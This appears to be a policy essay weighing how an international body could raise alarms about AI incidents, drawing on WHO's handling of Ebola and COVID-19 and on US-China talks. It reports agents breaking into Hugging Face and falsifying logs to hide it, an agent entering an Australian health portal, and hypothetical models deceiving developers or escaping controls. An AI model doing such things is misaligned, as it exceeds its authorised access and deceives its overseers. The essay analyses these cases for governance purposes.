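National AI safety and security institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can see more of the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the institutes' agreements with leading developers give them access that other institutions lack. But this access is largely voluntary, and each institute answers to its own government. An international network of institutes, launched in 2024 without China, lets them test models together but has no overall head who could issue a warning.

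Most rules on reporting AI incidents are national or regional. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Official guidance from that September sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's voluntary code for developers allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports go to domestic or EU authorities, so other countries may never see them.

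Many governments have little information to pass on anyway. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. An alerting body that relied on reports from its members, as WHO does, would receive few at first.

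### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the agreement at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, along with plans for a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House used "SI" (super intelligence), President Trump's preferred name for AI. The published sentences about the line do not define an incident.

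Two months later the channel still seemed to be mostly a plan. In late September, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, described it as a concept and said the two sides had not settled who would decide whether something was a serious threat to national security. In early November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming talks would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

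Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither article mentions the incident channel starting work. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date of the next round of the dialogue as 27 November.

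Experts also disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that either side notify the other when an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would trigger frequent notifications, while Chan's might not be met for years. Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

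The line could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before that happens.

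A bilateral line warns only one other state, so it is not an alerting body. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the US government could explain itself to the Chinese government without warning other countries that use the same hospital software. There would also be no secretariat, so each government would decide whether to report on itself.

The channel's link to trade talks adds another pressure. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads it for China, and both also negotiate on trade. An official deciding whether to admit an accident might be bargaining over tariffs with the same people that week, which would be a strong reason to wait.

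China and the United States also disagree about global governance of AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. It therefore looks unlikely that both countries will willingly join a global alerting body soon.

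### Proposals that borrow from WHO

The most detailed proposal for deciding which incidents deserve an international response is a set of eight criteria. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, arrange them as a flowchart:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a developer's loss of control? If so, it is escalated at once.
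4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. Has harm occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident ends in one of three ways: an escalation, which calls for international coordination; an alert, which calls for sharing information or support; or a discard. The third criterion comes from the IHR, which require a government to notify WHO of a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how far it spreads.

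Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents, then varied the details to see what changed the result. Five incidents resulted in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard. The criteria worked reliably when an incident began at a definite moment, caused severe harm and had an identifiable AI cause, as with a state-sponsored hacking campaign. The discards included a case of military AI targeting, which was discarded at the second step, and an alleged plot to make the poison ricin.

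Fixed criteria like these would give an alerting body less room for deference than WHO has. In eastern Congo, the Emergency Committee could advise against a declaration partly because its members thought one would not help. A body bound by the third criterion could not use that reason, because a theft of weights would trigger an escalation whether or not it seemed useful.

But someone would still have to judge the facts. In the test, a case of "strategic misalignment" by an autonomous agent led only to an alert, although it was classed as loss of control and a developer's loss of control triggers immediate escalation. The difference must be how much control the developer had lost, which a government or company under scrutiny would dispute. A powerful state could also easily invoke the exclusion at the second step by saying that the system was military. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions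 but accept those in existing law.

The criteria do not specify who would apply them against a government's wishes. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado refer to "the actor responsible for determining whether a trigger condition has been met" without naming one. They stress that this actor would need the right data. For example, some state-run influence campaigns had shown no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and investigative journalists had detected them.

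Chatham House's proposal relies more on existing institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements before a crisis, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and to give national safety institutes formal powers to respond when set conditions are met. This partly settles who decides, but it leaves the decision to a national authority. An American institute would decide whether to raise the alarm about an American model, and the democratic accountability that the report requires would also leave the institute open to influence by American politicians.

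Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a warning. They think crises are least likely to produce cooperation when their origins are contested, experts have become politicised, and people can blame a specific actor. They were more hopeful about a crisis like that of 2008, which hit all the major economies at once. By these criteria, an incident that begins inside one American or Chinese company would look more like COVID-19, because the other country would know whom to blame.

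The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) instead favours a UN-centred system and draws on how states govern other global problems. It calls for inclusive, authoritative and efficient arrangements. These aims could conflict under pressure, since including the United States and China in every decision would make an alarm about either slower and weaker.

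An AI version of WHO's Emergency Committee would also have trouble finding independent members. Governments employed at least half of the COVID-19 committee. Many of the people who understand the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them, have worked for them, or hope to. A committee could exclude anyone with such ties, but it might then lack the knowledge to question what a company told it.

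### The four channels applied to AI

The affected state in an AI alarm would often be the United States or China, because companies in those countries build most of the leading systems. The state's strongest means of pressure would probably be control of information, which even poor countries have over WHO. But while a health ministry usually has the case numbers, the records of what an AI system did are held by the company, and the government may not have seen them. Wilkinson and colleagues write that most regulators cannot test the most capable models themselves and rely on what developers report or choose to show. Information would therefore reach an alerting body through the company and then the government, and either could withhold it.

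Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. It is therefore hard to imagine either government at present giving inspectors a right of entry like the one they had in Iraq.

Military secrecy would hide some incidents completely. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in spring 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot's output wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding operation had begun when a senior analyst noticed the error. CNN cited four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry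 said it was not aware of the matter. If the account is right, this was one of the most dangerous AI errors of the year, but an alerting body could have learned of it only from a leak. The second step of Gomez and colleagues' flowchart would also exclude the incident wherever the rules exclude military use.

Some reasons for secrecy would be good. An alert that described how an agent had escaped its controls could help others repeat the attack, and one that described a model's abilities could reveal its developer's progress to a rival. As with trade disruption under the IHR, a secretariat could cite such a danger honestly or as an excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

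An alarm about AI would also cause different harms from an alarm about disease. Customers might drop a company's products, investors might sell its shares, and a foreign competitor might gain, but other countries would have no reason to stop the affected state's travellers. The losses would fall on a few companies with direct access to their government. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes that might see a public warning about an American model as a threat to national security. In the threshold model, this would raise C, the expected cost of warning.

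Several governments could afford to fund an AI alerting body together, since Britain alone committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI safety institute in 2023. But a body that tested advanced models would also need computing power and access to the models, which a handful of companies control. A company could punish it for an embarrassing finding by ending its access, even if no government cut its budget. Company funding would be no safer, since payments from drug makers to WHO's advisers were enough to cast doubt on the 2009 influenza alarm.

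Giving every member state one vote may protect the head of an AI alerting body on paper, since the United States and China would have only two votes between them. But the United States had only one vote at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and still got its director-general, José Bustani, removed. Officials who run national institutes have even less protection, because the government that appoints them can usually replace them without asking any other country.

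The last channel, public attack and withdrawal, might affect an AI body before it existed. WHO relied on American money for its programmes, so it had much to lose when the United States left. An AI body that began without the United States would have no American money to lose, and might find it easier to speak about American systems. But it would also have no claim on American data, and Washington could dismiss its warnings as the work of outsiders.

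Each government might also press the body to raise alarms about the other's companies. According to Huxiu, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies on 8 September of "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a rival's model. Bessent says that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. These charges may be true, but Washington would benefit if an international body repeated them, just as it wanted inspectors to support its case against Iraq in 2003. The secretariat would need to resist American pressure to raise an alarm as firmly as it resisted American pressure to stay silent.

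### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about delay

Several incidents in 2026 give a little evidence about who discloses an AI accident and how soon. The dates in the table come from public accounts by the companies, governments and journalists involved.

| Incident | First to notice | When others learned | Known state pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | None |
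| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health data portal, June | OpenAI, in August | Australia was told in September | None |
| US military AI error over a Chinese ship, spring | A senior American analyst | CNN reported it on 18 September | The state kept its own error secret |

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. According to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built with models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into it during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible. An early warning came from the victim, and OpenAI said nothing until 20 July, apparently because it did not know its agents were involved.

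The Australian case is more troubling. From June to August, OpenAI apparently did not know about the intrusion, so nobody there could have reported it. But it then found out before Australia did, and the Australian government could not protect its portal or look for other damage until someone told it. The public record does not show whether OpenAI was still investigating, wanted legal advice or feared embarrassment.

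No available source suggests that the US government asked OpenAI to wait in either case. Both cases are therefore evidence of company delay, which can happen without state pressure, and they do not show how the US government would treat an international body that wanted to publish. Both also became public within months, so they cannot represent incidents that a company or government kept secret.

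Existing law might not have forced a faster report. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law and the EU's AI Act mostly require harm before a developer must report. Under the California law, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Laws like these could leave a developer free not to report an intrusion into a government's data portal that hurt nobody, although that government would badly want to know.

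Company delay could also make state pressure harder to detect. A government that preferred silence would not need to ask for it if the company was already keeping quiet for its own reasons, and outsiders would see only a slow disclosure. Even an alerting body that held the correspondence might find nothing from the government in it, just as the June 2014 memo to Margaret Chan recorded no threat.

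Britain's AI Security Institute provides more hopeful evidence. In December 2024 it published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. It has also publicly reported that users can get around the safeguards of models it has tested. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the British government as focused on securing American investment, which would have given officials some reason to avoid embarrassing an American company.

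The British findings are limited evidence of independence, because the institute largely depends on developers' cooperation for its access, its tests involved no real victims, and no source describes an American objection. A harder test would come if the institute wanted to publish something that both an American developer and the White House wanted to suppress. Still, a public body did publish weaknesses in leading models, which some people would have expected commercial and diplomatic ties to prevent.

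### Why warning about AI could be easier or harder

An AI alerting body would have some advantages over WHO in January 2020. An AI agent that attacks computers abroad leaves traces on machines that its home government does not control. Hugging Face could investigate its own servers without asking OpenAI, and a foreign government could do the same. WHO learned from unofficial reports in December 2019 that something was wrong in Wuhan, but nearly all the patients were still in China. If an agent's first victims are in several countries, one state cannot keep the others ignorant by refusing visas to investigators.

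Outsiders can also examine many AI systems without entering the country where they were developed. Some developers, including many Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, so any laboratory with enough computing power can test them. Other companies sell access over the internet. By contrast, WHO and the rest of the world could not see the genome of the new coronavirus until a Shanghai laboratory defied its government and released it.

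European law could give an alerting body another source of information. A company that offers its most capable models in the EU has reporting duties there, whatever its home government prefers. If the EU shared what it received with the alerting body, neither the US nor the Chinese government could cut off all official information about its own companies. But the EU might hesitate to share it. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the EU has already softened its approach to technology, partly for fear of an American backlash.

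Victims abroad usually detect an intrusion before they can identify its cause. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI had the records that tied the attack to OpenAI's agents. Without those records, an alerting body could warn only of unknown attackers, which is much less useful than telling other countries which model to block. It might also wrongly accuse a state. A government that wanted to protect one of its companies could exploit that uncertainty for weeks.

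Some of the most serious dangers would harm no one abroad until it was too late, so foreign hospitals, companies and ministries would have nothing to detect. For example, a company might find in its own tests that an unreleased model deceives its developers or could help someone make a biological weapon. In such cases, an alerting body would depend on the developer, an employee willing to talk, or a government with access to the model, much as WHO depended on China in the first week of January 2020.

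Other harms have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They call this a "standing condition" because the harm continues across a large population and isn't tied to a single incident. They suggest raising an alarm when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. That requires a baseline, but companies do not yet measure such harms in the same way. A body that waited for agreement on the baseline would look slow, but nobody could say when it should have raised the alarm.

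An AI alerting body may differ from WHO most in how often it would have to offend a great power. WHO's alarms have mostly concerned countries with little power over it, so its staff could practise, make mistakes and build a reputation before they had to confront China. An AI alerting body would have few easy cases to learn from. Its first serious alarm could well concern a company in the United States or China, and both governments would learn from how it handled that alarm how much pressure it could take.

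## Which safeguards would have changed the decisions

Two past decisions can help test the proposals for protecting WHO from pressure. In June 2014 Margaret Chan's advisers argued against declaring an Ebola emergency and even against convening the Emergency Committee, and Chan did neither until August. On 22 January 2020 the COVID-19 committee split, and Tedros did not declare an emergency until eight days later. The question for each safeguard is whether the same people, with the same information and worries, would probably have raised the alarm sooner. Any answer is a judgement about what would have happened under different rules.

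Most of the proposals come from official reviews. Four commissions reported after the Ebola epidemic, and *Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016) compared their recommendations, though several co-authors had served on those commissions. After COVID-19, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response made bolder proposals, but states have mostly weakened them or left them out.

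| Independent Panel's recommendation, May 2021 | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dues cover two-thirds of the base budget, and an organised fundraising round covers the rest | States agreed on half by 2030–31 |
| The Director-General serves a single seven-year term | Five years, renewable once |
| WHO may publish outbreak information at once, without a government's approval | WHO "should" inform other states if a government refuses its help and the risk is large enough |
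| WHO gets short-notice access to sites, samples and standing visas for its experts | Entry still requires the government's consent |
| Declarations follow the precautionary principle where warranted, and clear, published criteria | The 2024 amendments include no such presumption |
| The Emergency Committee is fully transparent in its membership and working methods | WHO publishes names and a summary, and the members deliberate in private |

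### Presuming danger until the evidence shows otherwise

The Independent Panel thought the alert system was biased towards inaction, because officials act only when the weight of evidence requires it. It wanted them to presume danger and act unless evidence showed that action was unnecessary. For emergency declarations, it wanted this approach only "where warranted, as in the case of respiratory infections".

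A presumption of danger had the best chance of changing the January 2020 decision. The committee said that the extent of transmission between people was still unclear, and under this safeguard that uncertainty would have counted in favour of an alarm. Withholding data would also have been less useful to China, because it would have had to disclose data to lower WHO's estimate of the danger. However, some members also disliked the all-or-nothing nature of a declaration, and the presumption would not have changed that.

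The panel's wording might not have covered Ebola, which is not a respiratory infection. A broader rule would have undermined WHO's argument in June 2014 that the outbreak was a regional problem. But Sylvie Briand thought a declaration would do no good, and the memo to Chan warned that governments would see it as hostile. Only a duty to declare whenever the legal conditions were met would have overridden those objections.

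Such a rule could produce too many alarms. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, said that nobody wanted WHO to be "crying wolf every other day" (Ravelo, 2021, *Helen Clark*). If doctors found 40 unexplained clusters of respiratory disease in a year and only one was dangerous, a rule that set off the full alarm each time would be wrong 39 times, and governments would soon stop listening. It would be safer to presume only that the disease spreads between people, and still judge its severity on the evidence.

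Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify raising an alarm about AI before anyone has confirmed harm. There must be little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm if nobody acts, and no single actor who can see both the risk and the resulting damage. The theft of a model's weights could meet all three, since the developer may see the theft but not what the thieves do next.

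Automatic triggers also encourage evasion. California's law sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that it doesn't provide for adding related incidents together, so a company could report a series of failures separately and stay below the threshold each time. EU rules avoid this by requiring financial firms to combine computer incidents with the same root cause. A government could also abuse a trigger by reporting minor incidents at a rival's companies until one set off an alarm.

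### A lower level of alert

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel wanted an alert level below the PHEIC at which the Emergency Committee would start work. A review committee developed this idea into a proposed "International Public Health Alert" in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016). It thought states should implement the existing IHR rather than amend them. WHO still had no such level in January 2020, when the COVID-19 committee asked for one.

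The next review committee, in 2021, advised against adding an alert level below the PHEIC. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* (2021) reports that the members accepted that a lower level might bring in resources earlier and make governments less afraid to report. But it would not make states comply with the IHR, and it could mislead them about an outbreak that needed global attention while still confined to one region. According to slides WHO published on the committee's work, nobody had settled who would issue the alert or how WHO's response would differ from its usual outbreak notices. The committee preferred that WHO publish its risk assessments more assertively, perhaps as a "World Alert and Response Notice". States added a level in 2024, but it sits above the PHEIC, so it cannot help officials who hesitate to issue the first alert.

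If a lower level of alert had existed, the committee would probably have recommended it on 22 or 23 January 2020, since several members wanted one. The alert might have achieved little, because most governments did little even after the full emergency declaration a week later. In June 2014 Briand was looking for something milder than a declaration, and a lower alert might have suited her. But her colleagues feared that governments would resent even a meeting, so they might have feared a lower alert as well.

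The threshold model shows another drawback. For the strong state in that model, a full alarm was worthwhile once the chance of real danger, p, exceeded 0.50. Suppose a lower alert averts a loss of 40 instead of 100, costs 5 instead of 20 if it is false, and provokes a reaction worth 10 instead of 40. The expected net benefits are then:

Full alarm: 100p − 20(1 − p) − 40 = 120p − 60

Lower alert: 40p − 5(1 − p) − 10 = 45p − 15

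The lower alert becomes worthwhile at p = 0.33, so a secretariat that would have stayed silent at 0.40 now issues a warning. But the lower alert remains the better choice until p reaches 0.60, so between 0.50 and 0.60 it replaces the full alarm the secretariat would otherwise have raised. The numbers are invented, but any graded scale lets a nervous official choose a weaker warning over the full alarm.

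An AI alerting body would face this problem often, because a great power that could not prevent an alert would bargain for a lower one. One remedy would be for a lower alert to become a full one after a set period, say two weeks, unless the body published its reasons for not raising it.

### Declaring first, or meeting on a schedule

In May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency before the committee had met. He could do so because both affected governments agreed. China did not agree in January 2020. If the IHR had let him declare over its objection and seek advice afterwards, the split committee could not have stopped him. He would probably have waited anyway, since he told reporters that the outbreak was not yet a global emergency. The same power would have changed nothing in June 2014, because Chan's advisers opposed both a meeting and a declaration. Declaring first also concentrates the pressure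 on the director-general, who may want to be re-appointed.

The panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine proposed that a standing emergency committee make declarations itself, more openly and without political influence, according to CIDRAP's *Ebola review calls for reforms to boost global outbreak response*. WHO has not adopted this, and the Director-General still convenes each committee and makes the decision.

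A standing committee might have changed the outcome in 2014. Chan's advisers could describe a meeting as hostile because meetings were exceptional. A committee that met every month would have discussed Ebola in April, May and June without singling out Guinea. Gostin and colleagues record a similar proposal from a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine, for a "watch list" of outbreaks that WHO would send to governments every day and publish every week. A government would have less reason to take offence at a weekly list than at a special announcement.

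In 2020 a standing committee could have met in the first half of January, but by the 22nd it would probably have been as divided as the actual committee, because similar experts would have been reading the same data. It would also be hard to protect from political pressure, because someone has to appoint the members, and states would compete for seats that carried the power to declare an emergency.

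An AI alerting body could combine the two approaches. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a committee that took a week to assemble would have met after it ended. The head of the body could issue an alarm at once, and a standing committee could confirm or withdraw it within days. A regular bulletin could cover incidents in every country, so an entry about an American or Chinese company would look routine.

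### Publishing votes and reasons

The 2021 review committee recommended that an Emergency Committee not be required to reach consensus and that its report include divergent views, Devex reported. Tedros went some way towards this in 2022, when he disclosed how many members had opposed and supported an mpox declaration.

Publishing committee votes would not have helped in June 2014, because no committee had met, and would have added little in January 2020, because WHO already said publicly that the members disagreed. In 2014, a duty to explain why the Director-General had not convened a committee would have been more useful. Chan's staff could hardly have told the public that Guinea might see a meeting as a hostile act, but they could have given their other reason, that Ebola was a regional problem, which they seem to have believed.

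Publishing how each committee member voted would give governments a new means of pressure. A ministry could check whether its employee on the committee had voted as it wanted, and in 2020 China's ambassador could have seen which members had ignored his government's objections. But hiding the members' names, as WHO did in 2009, also caused distrust.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the members' names and interests, the vote totals, and the arguments, but keep individual votes sealed for some years. On an AI committee, this would also protect experts who work for the companies under discussion, or hope to. It would protect them less if only one or two members had the expertise to make a particular argument.

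### A right to publish and to investigate

Permission to publish would probably have changed neither decision. In 2014 WHO was already publishing case figures, which annoyed Guinea. In January 2020 WHO's officials kept quiet about their lack of data because they feared losing China's cooperation, and permission would not have removed that fear.

The 2021 review committee suggested a narrower power. If a government did not answer a request for verification, WHO would share already public but unverified information about what it considered a significant risk. China sent its first details on 3 January, so this power would also have made little difference.

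A duty to publish would have been more effective than a right to publish. WHO could be required to post, for every outbreak, what information it had requested, when, and what it had received. By the second week of January 2020, such a notice would have shown how little China had supplied. Officials would not have had to decide whether to criticise China, because WHO would have published the same kind of notice for every country, including Tanzania. An affected state could still respond by sending less information, but the public would be able to see that it had done so.

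A right to investigate could have mattered more. Experts with standing visas and a right to samples could have reached Wuhan in the first week of January 2020, about two weeks before WHO's team did. On 22 January, the committee might then have had the evidence it said it lacked. Access was a smaller problem in June 2014 because WHO had sent specialists to Conakry that spring.

This assumes that China would have honoured the right. The IHR contain no penalty for refusing, although a clear refusal would have been a warning. Even the IAEA's access in Iraq depended on a Security Council mandate and an American threat to invade. The Independent Panel acknowledged that member states had been reluctant to give WHO such powers. In 2015, Michael Osterholm, who directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP, said it was unclear whether countries would let one body come in quickly and sometimes pre-empt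 their own officials.

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel proposed that WHO's representative in each country have an independent voice and the Director-General's full support when challenged by a government. That would give local staff less reason to soften their reports, though it would not open a closed laboratory.

An AI alerting body would need access to companies' records more than access to territory. Countries where a developer sells its products could require that access as a condition of sale, whatever the developer's home government wanted. A developer that refused would lose those markets, which is a stronger penalty than any in the IHR. The requirement would not cover military systems or models that a company uses only internally.

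### Compensating those who report

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel also tried to reduce the harm that makes governments fear an alarm. It suggested insurance that would pay out to a country in a health crisis, and asked for a study of sanctions against states that imposed unjustified travel or trade restrictions, with the World Trade Organization's practice as a precedent. The Independent Panel described the same problem six years later, writing that public health officials at every level "only see downsides" in drawing attention to an outbreak.

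Insurance suits the decision of June 2014 unusually well, because Briand feared that WHO's recommendations would hurt a poor country, and a guaranteed payment would have addressed part of that fear. In the African meningitis study, reports rose after governments could expect vaccine in return, which suggests that such rewards can work. Insurance would have meant little to China in 2020, and it would not have reassured a government concerned mainly about its credibility.

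Under a payment scheme, a government might also exaggerate an outbreak to collect money, while the scheme's donors would have a reason to argue against a declaration. The 2024 amendments did not penalize states that impose restrictions, as the travel bans on the DRC and Uganda in May 2026 showed.

Few taxpayers would want to compensate a rich AI company for an embarrassing warning. Aviation offers a better model, because international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, a precedent Gomez and colleagues cite. AI developers could get some protection from penalties if they reported incidents promptly, and could lose it if they hid them. The protection would have to exclude negligence.

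### A single seven-year term

Limiting the Director-General to a single term would remove the need to please governments before a second election. Chan had no such need in 2014, so the rule could have mattered only in 2020. No source shows that Tedros acted on a wish to be re-appointed, and even without that wish he would have faced a divided committee and had a reason to keep China's cooperation.

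States have kept the renewable five-year term, so the Director-General elected in 2027 will be able to seek a second term in 2032. Unless the rule changes, they will face the same conflict of interest during any emergency before then.

A single seven-year term also has risks. States that chose a timid or incompetent leader would be stuck with that person for the full term. A longer term also wouldn't prevent states from choosing someone unlikely to challenge them. The Harvard and London panel wanted a leader with the "character and capacity to challenge even the most powerful governments", according to CIDRAP, but the governments that vote may want the opposite. José Bustani's dismissal from the OPCW shows that a fixed term offers little protection if a majority can end it early.

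An AI alerting body that gives its leader a single term would therefore also need a rule on removal. The rule could require an independent tribunal to find grave misconduct before members voted. This would prevent a repeat of what happened to Bustani, who lost his post and won his case more than a year later. A government could still threaten to leave the body unless the leader resigned.

### Dues instead of donations

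For more than a decade, reviewers have asked for higher dues. Chan requested a 5% rise, but the World Health Assembly refused it. In 2015, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel called the refusal extremely disappointing and calculated that WHO's resources had lost a third of their purchasing power since 2000. Gostin and colleagues note that a UN panel then asked for a rise of at least 10%. States agreed to a much larger increase only after COVID-19, and it should bring dues to half of the base budget.

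The World Health Assembly approved a 20% rise in members' dues in 2023 and another in 2025, which together come to 44%. But the United States was due to pay about 22% of all dues. If nobody makes up its share, WHO's income from dues will be only about 12% higher than before the two rises.

Higher membership dues would probably have changed neither decision. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had no financial hold over WHO, and China gave WHO far less than the United States did. In both cases, WHO's staff feared losing access to information. Higher dues would help in other disputes, where a large donor might threaten to cut a voluntary grant.

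Dues still leave an organisation dependent on its richest members, because richer members owe more. If dues covered two-thirds of WHO's base budget and one state paid 22% of them, that state would supply about 15% of the budget, not much less than the American share before the withdrawal. Capping each member's share of the dues at 10% would cut that state's share of the budget to under 7%, but other members would have to pay more.

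An AI alerting body could start with such a cap, and its members could pay several years in advance. These measures would protect its salaries, but not its access to models and computing power.

### A second body with its own alarm

A second organisation with the power to declare an emergency might act when WHO does not. Africa CDC declared its own emergency over mpox in 2024, and the European Union gained a similar power in 2022. Neither organisation had this power in June 2014, when senior staff in WHO's Africa office wanted a declaration and Geneva discouraged it. An African agency with its own authority might have sided with them. But it would have answered to African governments, including Guinea's, and some of those governments later closed their borders. MSF gave public warnings that spring, but they did not produce an adequate response.

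In January 2020, a European alarm could have prompted some European governments to prepare without waiting for WHO. It might also have made it harder for WHO to keep hesitating. But Europe's experts would still have relied on China for most of their data, and might have been just as uncertain.

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel opposed parallel systems. The African Union was still planning its disease agency, Africa CDC, when the panel reported, and the panel wanted WHO to coordinate the agency and avoid duplication. Two emergency declarations with different meanings can confuse governments when they need to act quickly. Africa CDC's statute does not define the emergency the agency may declare or set criteria for declaring it, and it requires close consultation with the affected states. The agency could therefore repeat WHO's inconsistency and its deference. Neither organisation has enough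 money to supply vaccines and staff on its own.

A second alerting body helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each body wrongly stays silent in 30% of serious cases. If their failures are independent, both stay silent in only 9% of cases. If instead the same missing data or pressure from the same powerful state keeps both silent in 20% of cases, and their other failures are independent, both stay silent in about 21%. A second body also increases false alarms. If each independently raises one over 10% of harmless events, at least one of them will do so over 19%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a rival with the same members, donors and sources would probably add little protection.

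For AI, this favours a second body with different funders and its own evidence, such as logs from victims abroad or tests of models that anyone can download. It would need to publish its criteria for raising an alarm, or governments would trust whichever body suited them. If the United States and China each backed one, the two bodies might do little more than repeat their backers' accusations.

### Whether powerful states would allow it

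Every safeguard that makes an alerting body harder to control also gives a powerful state a reason to stay out. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments, even though these gave WHO no right to enter a country and no power to punish anyone. An AI treaty with surprise inspections would be much less likely to attract the United States or China.

A great power could also discourage others from joining. It could offer them better access to its models if they stayed out, or threaten their trade if they joined, as China's ambassador threatened Australia's trade over an inquiry. Small countries that depend on American or Chinese technology would find it hard to resist either.

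States could begin with the safeguards that don't require any great power's consent. A group of willing countries could set up an alerting body that publishes regular bulletins, cap each member's contributions, limit the body's leader to a single term, and set access conditions for companies that sell in their markets. The body would have less information than one that included the United States and China, and both could call it biased, but neither would have a vote on its leader or budget.

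The two middle columns of the table are judgements about what would probably have happened, and the records of 2014 and 2020 cannot prove them.

| Safeguard | Channel closed | Effect in 2014 (judgement) | Effect in 2020 (judgement) | Obstacle for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary rule | Information, in part | Small, unless it created a duty to declare | Probably an earlier alarm | Evasion of triggers and false alarms |
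| Lower level of alert | None fully; lowers the cost of warning | Possible | Probably a lower alert, with little effect on governments | Bargaining for the lower grade |
| Declaring before the committee meets | Delay through the committee | None | Unlikely | Pressure on one person |
| Standing committee | Leader's office, in part | Possible earlier alarm | An earlier meeting, probably the same split | Fights over seats |
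| Published votes and reasons | None fully; exposes weak reasons | Small | Small | Retaliation against experts |
| Right to publish | Information, in part | None | Small, unless it was a duty | Secrets and security risks |
| Right to investigate | Information and access | Small | Possible, if China complied | Refusal by companies and great powers |
| Insurance or no-blame reporting | Fear of economic harm | Possible | None | Excusing negligence |
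| Single seven-year term | Re-appointment | None | Small | Early removal |
| Mainly dues | Money, in part | None | None | Control of models and computing power |
| Second alarm | Control of a single body | Possible | Possible in Europe | Shared data and rival blocs |
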